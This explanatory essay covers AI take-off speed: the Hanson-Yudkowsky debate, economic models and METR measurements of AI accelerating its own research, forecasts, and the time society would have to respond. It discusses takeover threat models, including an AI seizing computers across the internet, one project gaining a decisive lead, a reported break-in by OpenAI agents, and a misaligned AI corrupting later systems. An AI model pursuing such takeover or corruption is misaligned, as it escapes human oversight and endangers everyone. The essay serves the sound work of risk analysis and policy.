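The 2008 debate was mostly about whether one project could take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the posts, opens with a business plan Hanson invented for a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. The company plans to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

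Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who had proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better and better tools for thinking. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. Few people have understood the future of a technology so well or been so well placed to benefit from self-improving tools. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to succeed where UberTool would fail.

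Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, and later titled a post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". The tools helped the engineers but didn't change their brains. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output became part of the competitor itself, and that this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and didn't see why AIs should build on their successes more easily than human teams with good tools.

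Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the conditions that would let one competitor get far ahead. Hanson's list included large differences in resources, gains that make further gains easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Shared standards and leaks of information would keep competitors closer together. The earliest form of life apparently eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky added that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes such a seizure easier to imagine, though the agents were very far from controlling the internet.

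Their disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether intelligence comes from a few deep insights or many small improvements. Yudkowsky expected a jump when an AI first understood AI theory well enough to do the research itself. If one insight could produce that jump, its discoverer might get a decisive lead before anyone copied it. If progress required thousands of separate improvements, other groups would find many of them too, and the leader would benefit from buying or borrowing theirs.

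*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's side as a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which one invention leads to another over decades or centuries. Hanson did expect innovations to accumulate this way, but he didn't rule out rapid change, and he forecast an economy that doubles within months. He even thought software copies of brains could plausibly produce a sudden gain, because a copy that almost works isn't very useful.

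The two men debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, and their later writings show that they still disagreed. In his technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using what it already has to improve itself. His earlier argument had treated moderate returns as a narrow, unlikely case. In the report, he discussed both local and distributed explosions and called the study of these returns an open problem.

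Hanson repeated his objection in 2014 after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He found it plausible that machines would eventually surpass people at nearly every mental task, but not that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could improve software faster than everyone else combined. He argued that better tools would help the project's rivals almost as much, and that if it kept its own tools secret, it would lose the income from selling them. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

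Leading AI developers in 2026 are much larger than the small projects Hanson had in mind, with huge computing resources and access to most published research. This weakens his comparison with a lone blacksmith. But there are several such developers, and each would have to outpace the others as well as the rest of the economy.

People can now test several of the disputed premises on real systems:

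| Disputed premise | Conclusion it affects | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each improvement makes the next at least as easy | Speed | The research effort behind successive improvements of equal size |
| AI systems can replace human researchers | Speed | The share of AI research that machines do without human help |
| Thinking takes up nearly all the time in research | Speed | The time projects spend waiting for experiments and equipment |
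| A small change can produce a large jump in ability | Suddenness | How often new systems land far above earlier trends |
| Better software could release a large surplus of computing power | Speed and suddenness | How much computing power new methods need for the same result |
| The leader can keep its advances to itself | One project's lead | How long competitors take to match a new ability |

These measurements come from machines that people still largely design. If returns fell sharply, or a threshold appeared, only after machines took over the design work, earlier data might not show it.

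## What models and measurements say about the speed

The dispute over hard and soft take-off depends largely on whether machines get better at AI research faster than the research gets harder. Economists have expressed this as an inequality, and AI companies have begun to publish some of the numbers needed to test it. These numbers are evidence about whether feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating and about how much AI has sped up research so far, but they do not directly show how long a take-off would last.

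### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask under what conditions AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers, chips and other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Having AI do all the research is neither necessary for it nor enough to guarantee it.

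The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a new training method needs half as much computing power to produce an equally capable model. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. The elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A corresponds to the exponent r in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, so A's percentage growth rate rises if r is above one and falls if r is below one.

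In industries from farming to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below one, so steady progress has required more and more research. AI adds another way for A to affect its own growth. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along the way, and acceleration sustains itself if

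d + p × q > 1

Here d is the direct effect of A on further progress, p is the response of AI capability to A, and q is the response of progress to AI capability.

Suppose d is 0.4, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so progress slows unless the company adds people or chips, even though its AI helps improve AI. If later models were more useful for research and q doubled to 1.6, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate without additional people or chips.

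The total can also fall back below one, because the parts of training that AI can't improve may come to limit overall efficiency. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

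The loop also requires only the abilities useful for AI research. Machines might become much better at optimising algorithms, and at other work that a computer can check, without improving as fast at the rest of what people pay for. That could be a hard take-off in a few fields but barely count as a take-off by Christiano's test, which depends on world output.

### The 15 per cent threshold

To apply data to the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed one: the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

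The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency triples each year, according to a 2024 estimate. The number of researchers at leading companies and the supply of chips have each also grown about threefold a year, so the return is about one.

For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that a five-point rise has accompanied a doubling in the length of task a model can complete. Based on how the index rises with the computing power used in training, tripling algorithmic efficiency should add about seven points, assuming that better algorithms are worth as much as the extra computing power they replace. The corresponding elasticity is 6.5.

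With a return of one, the remaining factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much. The size of a point doesn't affect the result, because if Epoch AI had made each point half as large, the required productivity gain per point would also be about half as large.

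Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity has been about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared. Anthropic released its first coding agent alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out at about 9 per cent a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15 per cent a point, the staff would have been more than nine times as productive.

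The fourfold figure is probably much too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff gave up AI and each did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes this comparison and judges it very unlikely to hold. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point.

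However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest point might bring a gain of more than 15 per cent.

The threshold is no more certain than the survey, because published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than threefold to tenfold a year. The table shows how the threshold would vary with these estimates if research effort still tripled every year.

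| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

At tenfold progress, even the 9 per cent estimate would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. The method also works best when growth is steady, and growth is least likely to be steady if AI has begun to accelerate research.

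Spending can also be used to estimate how strongly research effort responds to capability. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, this response should equal the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. For the response to reach 0.15, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. Outsiders don't know this share. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days, which may be more than many researchers earn, but companies also spend heavily on computing power for experiments, which lowers the share spent on running AI.

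### A software-only explosion

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems did all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed. As in the model that Ord examined, more efficient software then lets the same chips do the work of more researchers. Whether progress accelerates depends only on whether the return to research (the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles) is above one. Eth and Davidson compared estimates from several kinds of software, including image recognition, and concluded that it probably is.

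The main weakness of this method is that companies were also buying more chips during the years it covers. Some of the progress it attributes to researchers may have come from running more experiments, in which case the return would be lower with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of one, which would put a fully automated laboratory exactly on the boundary.

A return above one doesn't necessarily make a take-off short. Suppose additional AI researchers never duplicate one another's work, and software efficiency first takes a month to double, which is already longer than Vinge's 100 hours. With a return of 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before. The tenth takes 11 days, and all ten, which make the software 1,024 times as efficient, take about six months. With a return of three, the tenth doubling takes 11 hours, but all ten take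 more than two and a half months.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran a model of this kind many times with different values for three unknowns: the initial speed-up when AI takes over research, the return to research, and how far software is from its ultimate limits. Their median value for the return to research was 1.2. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, would fit into less than one year, and a chance of about 20 per cent that more than ten years would.

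These probabilities depend on the ranges Davidson and Houlden chose for the unknowns, largely by judgement. The results are also in years of progress, which don't translate directly into a kind of take-off. If three years of progress at the recent pace separate human-level AI from superintelligence, take-off in their central case lasts less than a year, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. If the gap is thirty years of progress, the same explosion might reach its limits before it produces superintelligence.

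In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop such an explosion. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the mix of researchers and chips changed as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If chips can easily replace researchers, a company should buy many more chips per researcher as chips get cheaper, but if every researcher needs a fixed number of chips, the mix should hardly change.

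They got two contradictory answers. In their basic model, the elasticity of substitution was about 2.6, which means that a laboratory short of chips could make up for much of the shortage with more AI researchers. When they accounted for experiments growing along with the leading models, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips. Data from four companies aren't enough to choose between these models. The answer matters because experiments used about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap test, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

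There may be a similar bottleneck in training. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If AI researchers kept improving algorithms but nobody added chips, capability would rise until efficiency matched training compute and then stop. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

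### How much Anthropic has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct measurement of feedback so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

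The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate includes unreleased Anthropic models, and an earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

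METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On that guess, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also said the index might overstate the change, because it measures tasks with answers that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. Naam notes that some of Anthropic's improvement came from catching up with competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

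Anthropic's staff believed the effect was much larger. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such a doubling would meet the 15 per cent condition if the new model scored less than about five ECI points above Mythos 5. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. The gap between twelvefold and twofold is also a good reason to distrust the fourfold figure behind the 9 per cent estimate.

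A doubled pace could be a one-time jump, so it doesn't show that acceleration has become self-sustaining. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said explaining what drove the acceleration might give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

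### How well AI does research

Other measurements cover only one part of the loop, what AI systems can do in a laboratory. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that METR's time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of tasks with checkable answers, public models now complete half of those that take skilled people up to 27 hours. A steady doubling time shows very fast progress but not acceleration.

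The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

The same METR study included tasks that call for more judgement, and AI did much worse on some of them. The models designed evaluations, but METR researchers found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If research comes to depend on such work, better coding will speed it up less and less.

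Records from real research also show lower success rates than the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs but 25 per cent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models.

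Naam concludes from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that the tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while projections from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Real tasks are also vaguer, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's comparison is still strong evidence against treating a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of a researcher's work.

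TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* points out that success at more tasks does not mean that science advances faster. The amount of code is an even weaker measure of progress. Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader estimate, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude models rated the work for this estimate under human supervision. If Claude could do that 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. So if METR's estimate of AI's effect is right, most of the acceleration must come from AI helping people with work they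 still lead, which is also what Anthropic staff told METR.

In July 2026, METR measured the cost of AI's contributions to AI research, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1 per cent gain took people about 16 hours, worth about $2,500, and that most of this time went on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve an already highly optimised version. The best, Opus 4.8, made training 1.5 per cent faster, and two older models produced no improvement. AI was cheaper than people only for small improvements, up to a budget of at most $3,300. This is a real but small contribution to AI research, and there are newer models now.

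*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose good experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, the AI decided what to try and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best of 24 human experts on each task. This made it 2.3 times as efficient, in line with a trend of AI efficiency doubling about every three months since December 2025. If this carries over to the largest models, it would ease the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied, because a laboratory could learn more from the same chips. But eight tasks can't show that it does, and the test doesn't cover choosing which problems are worth studying.

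Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than additional computing power to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. This strengthens the case that software alone could drive a take-off. It also suggests that outside researchers may have credited chips with some progress that came from algorithms, and correcting this would probably lower the 15 per cent threshold. However, Kaplan considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and he did not show that the algorithms would have improved as fast without it.

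### Forecasts

Many forecasters underestimated how soon AI would accelerate its own development. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who are experienced forecasters with strong records, gave 8 per cent. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that range, though it covers only one company.

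The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened the group's forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already accelerating one laboratory's research. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

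These forecasts can be compared with definitions that measure take-off in calendar time. If AI replaced the best researchers in March 2027 and surpassed experts at nearly everything by December, the transition would take nine months. That would be moderate on Bostrom's scale if the machines also surpassed all of humanity combined, but much longer than Vinge's 100 hours. Each date is uncertain by many months, however, so the forecasts don't settle how long the transition would take.

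The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May it asked a panel when AI would outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happened during the century. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster 2047. These forecasts are for a possible starting point for take-off and don't indicate how long take-off would then last.

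The distinction between narrow and broad abilities explains some of this difference, because AI might take over AI research in 2027 and still be worse than good professionals in a few occupations decades later. But it doesn't explain why the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds of AI surpassing experts at virtually everything before 2028. The two groups disagree about that date by about twenty years. The panel also answered several months before METR published its assessment.

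Neither forecast covers when world output will double, so neither applies directly to Christiano's definition. A slow take-off in his sense requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and businesses expect far less from AI. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise their firm's output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

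## How the speed affects foresight and the time to respond

If machines take nine months to go from human level to superintelligence, people have nine months to react while it is happening, but they may not be able to tell what they should be reacting to. Speed and foreseeability vary independently in ordinary life, and a take-off could likewise be fast or slow, and either foreseeable or not.

| Combination | Ordinary example | Take-off of this kind |
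|---|---|---|
| Fast, foreseeable | A microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. The howl builds within a second or so, and any sound engineer knows it will rise until the amplifier can go no louder. | An AI built to win a war becomes superintelligent in three days, and its side wins. |
| Fast, unforeseeable | On the evening of 9 November 1989, an East German spokesman announced by mistake that people could cross the border at once. The Berlin Wall was open before midnight, and Germany was one country within a year. | An experiment succeeds unexpectedly, and within days a mind whose goals nobody knows is making the important decisions. |
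| Slow, foreseeable | Populations age. Statisticians can estimate how many 70-year-olds there will be in 2060, because those people are already adults. | Over thirty years, machines surpass people in one occupation after another, in the order that forecasters expected. |
| Slow, unforeseeable | Technology and ideas changed the world between 1925 and 2025. | Machines improve for forty years and end up running a civilisation that nobody at the start could have described. |

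In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use the example of the last century, which brought the atomic bomb, the contraceptive pill, the digital computer and the internet. They argue that many of the century's main challenges were not close to foreseeable in 1925, however hard someone tried. People coped partly because they saw each invention arrive and usually had years to get used to it.

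Faster progress makes foresight less useful. Suppose forecasters can foresee the next five years of technical progress at its ordinary rate. If progress becomes ten times as fast, those five years of progress take six months. The forecasters know as much as before about each step, but a law that takes two years to pass must now deal with inventions that nobody could foresee when drafting began.

### Vinge's hope for a soft take-off

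In his slides of September 2005, Vinge found many reasons to be hopeful about the Singularity if it came as a soft take-off, but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. He thought a hard take-off would begin more like a natural disaster than a social change, and might be "beyond any rational planning by ourselves". It might start as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or even as an accidental marketing coup.

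Vinge did not expect bans on research to help. He had argued in 1993 that automation brings such large competitive advantages that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets them first. He preferred to encourage intelligence amplification, which uses technology to make people more capable. Researchers with amplified abilities might keep up as the runaway approached. This might not slow the transition, but it could allow some thought and control during it. The internet could also let very large numbers of people follow what was happening and give advice.

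Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected to amplifying human intelligence because people carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from evolution, while a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Vinge accepted that the danger was real. He suggested encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. Vinge (2010) added that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly. His remedy for a hard take-off therefore works only if the amplification is gradual.

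Chess gives some evidence of how long people can keep up with machines. In the 1993 essay, Vinge proposed that human-computer teams be allowed in tournaments. Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat the best programs playing alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Vinge noted a similar limit in 2010, writing that machines and networks had much more room to grow than a few billion people did. He claimed only that people could keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them.

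A different plan for a gentler take-off is to start it sooner. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI's strategy assumes that this is the safest course. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that if developers find better algorithms now, fewer will remain for AI systems to discover later, which could make the fastest period of progress less extreme. However, starting sooner leaves people fewer years to prepare.

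### One project's lead in a soft take-off

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could take over even if a slower take-off gave its rivals more time to catch up. He assumed that the transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and estimated a chance of more than 30 per cent that one project would become able to take over the world if it chose to.

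His argument starts with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that a great power with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of it would take between three years and about four months. Technology companies often have leads of that length. A company could keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones, and spies and leakers would still work at roughly human speed. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but made its first bomb four years after the United States did.

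Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had assumed that a lead measured in years would stay the same as progress accelerated. Suppose a leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 50 a year, so its lead is two years. If the rivals speed up to 500 a year, that lead shrinks to about ten weeks. The lead needed for conquest also shrinks, from thirty years to three, but remains 1,500 ideas. Acceleration alone therefore brings the leader no closer to conquest.

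The result is different if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo compared this with two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, but the distance between them grows. Ord worries that the gap between the best AI system and a rival a few months behind could grow in the same way. At ten times the usual pace, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. Published discoveries help both projects equally, so they shorten the leader's advantage in time.

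Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he did not rule out a decisive lead. He thought a company could probably gain one if it was doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a take-off lasting several years. He imagined such a company, with better technology than its opponents, capturing its own government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting a war. He now directs the AI Futures Project and favours delay. *AI 2040*, a plan he wrote with colleagues, has the United States and China open their AI research to each other to avoid a race, according to a Lawfare podcast. Vinge would probably have doubted that such an agreement could last.

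### Decisions that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A transition of nearly ten years is soft by Vinge's definition, but it could still leave people very little time to make particular decisions. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

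If everything, including human thought, sped up tenfold, history would follow the same course in a tenth of the time. But human thought and political procedures would not keep pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

One answer is to make superintelligence safe and then leave the other problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much better. But other problems would arise before a superintelligence could help. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came later. AI might also disrupt public debate before anyone had AI good enough to repair the damage.

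Some opportunities would also disappear early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and people need years of training to understand the choices they face. Political leaders and chief executives usually serve for several years, so those in office when a take-off begins may still be there when it ends.

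Rivals may be able to bargain over power only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China, for example, could each promise to share the benefits if it won. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. The expected share is the same, so the bargain appeals only to a country that values its first fifth of the resources more than each later fifth. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The promise must therefore be binding in advance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't show how to do that.

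### When safeguards fall behind

Faster research would help people make AI safer as well as more powerful, but Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI abilities might advance faster than safety research, discussion inside the company, and society's understanding.

In a hypothetical case, a dangerous new ability and the safeguard against it each take twelve months to develop, so they arrive together. Machines can do all the work on the ability but only half of it on the safeguard, because the other half consists of trials with people and official approval. If machines do their part ten times as fast, the ability arrives after about five weeks and the safeguard after more than six months. The world is then unprotected for over five months, although both arrived sooner than they would have without machines.

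The imbalance is not inevitable, because people can choose what to automate. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's *AI tools for existential security* argues for accelerating the AI applications that help people deal with such risks. In the hypothetical case, better tools might reduce the number of trials needed, but even faster machines would not shorten each trial.

Ord gives two more reasons for concern. If progress becomes ten times as fast and companies still release a model every six months, each release contains five years of ordinary progress. Society then loses the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. An AI with bad goals could also corrupt every later system it helped to build. Ord suggests several restrictions, including a limit on how much ability may increase each month and compulsory pauses at certain levels. Such a limit would make a take-off softer,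 but regulators would need a reliable measure of ability to enforce it.

### Changes that people don't agree have happened

A soft take-off gives people time to respond, but they may spend it arguing about whether a take-off is happening. In his 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge discussed the roboticist Rodney Brooks's suggestion that the singularity might happen without anyone noticing. Vinge thought this most likely if humanity and its networks together became the superhuman being, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player.

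MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "boiling the frog" problem, because no single advance may be large enough for people to agree that something serious is happening. They propose agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, similarly suggests that governments should revise any plans that assume slow progress once AI automates 50 per cent of AI research.

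Whether a company has passed such a threshold depends on what is measured. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, so those companies would already have passed a threshold of half of all code. But by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026. A company that wanted to avoid triggering a response could choose the second measure, so any agreement would have to specify the measure as well as the percentage.

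Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities appear in the late 2020s. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so an annual report could be badly out of date before the next one appeared. Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to track the automation of their own research, but that competition may make them reluctant to share the results.

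### Precursors

Researchers have described what they would treat as a warning. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), they most often named coding ability as a milestone that would considerably change their views. One participant's example was an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error, and another suggested looking for AI that made researchers ten times as productive. The second milestone may already have been reached, depending on whether one believes the polls of Anthropic's staff or METR's much lower estimate of the company's speed-up.

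Two participants named as a milestone companies keeping their best models for internal use to gain an advantage in research. Kokotajlo had predicted in 2019 that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in the transition. Outsiders might notice the silence, but they would then know less about how far the models had advanced, which would hide other milestones from them.

These signs largely rule out a take-off "without obvious precursors", if Vinge meant that there would be no public warning that machines might soon surpass people. That is true at least of a take-off that grows out of today's leading models. AI writes most of its developers' code and has probably helped Anthropic improve its models faster.

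But Vinge's comparison with avalanches and earthquakes suggests a narrower meaning, that no sign would show when the event was about to begin. Seismologists can identify a dangerous fault and estimate the chance of a large earthquake over thirty years, but they can't predict the day it will happen. Similarly, the evidence from 2026 gives people reason to prepare, but it doesn't rule out a jump that takes less than 100 hours and surprises even the researchers who cause it. Even the general warning might have misled people about where to look if the decisive experiment that Vinge imagined used a new method in a laboratory that nobody was watching.
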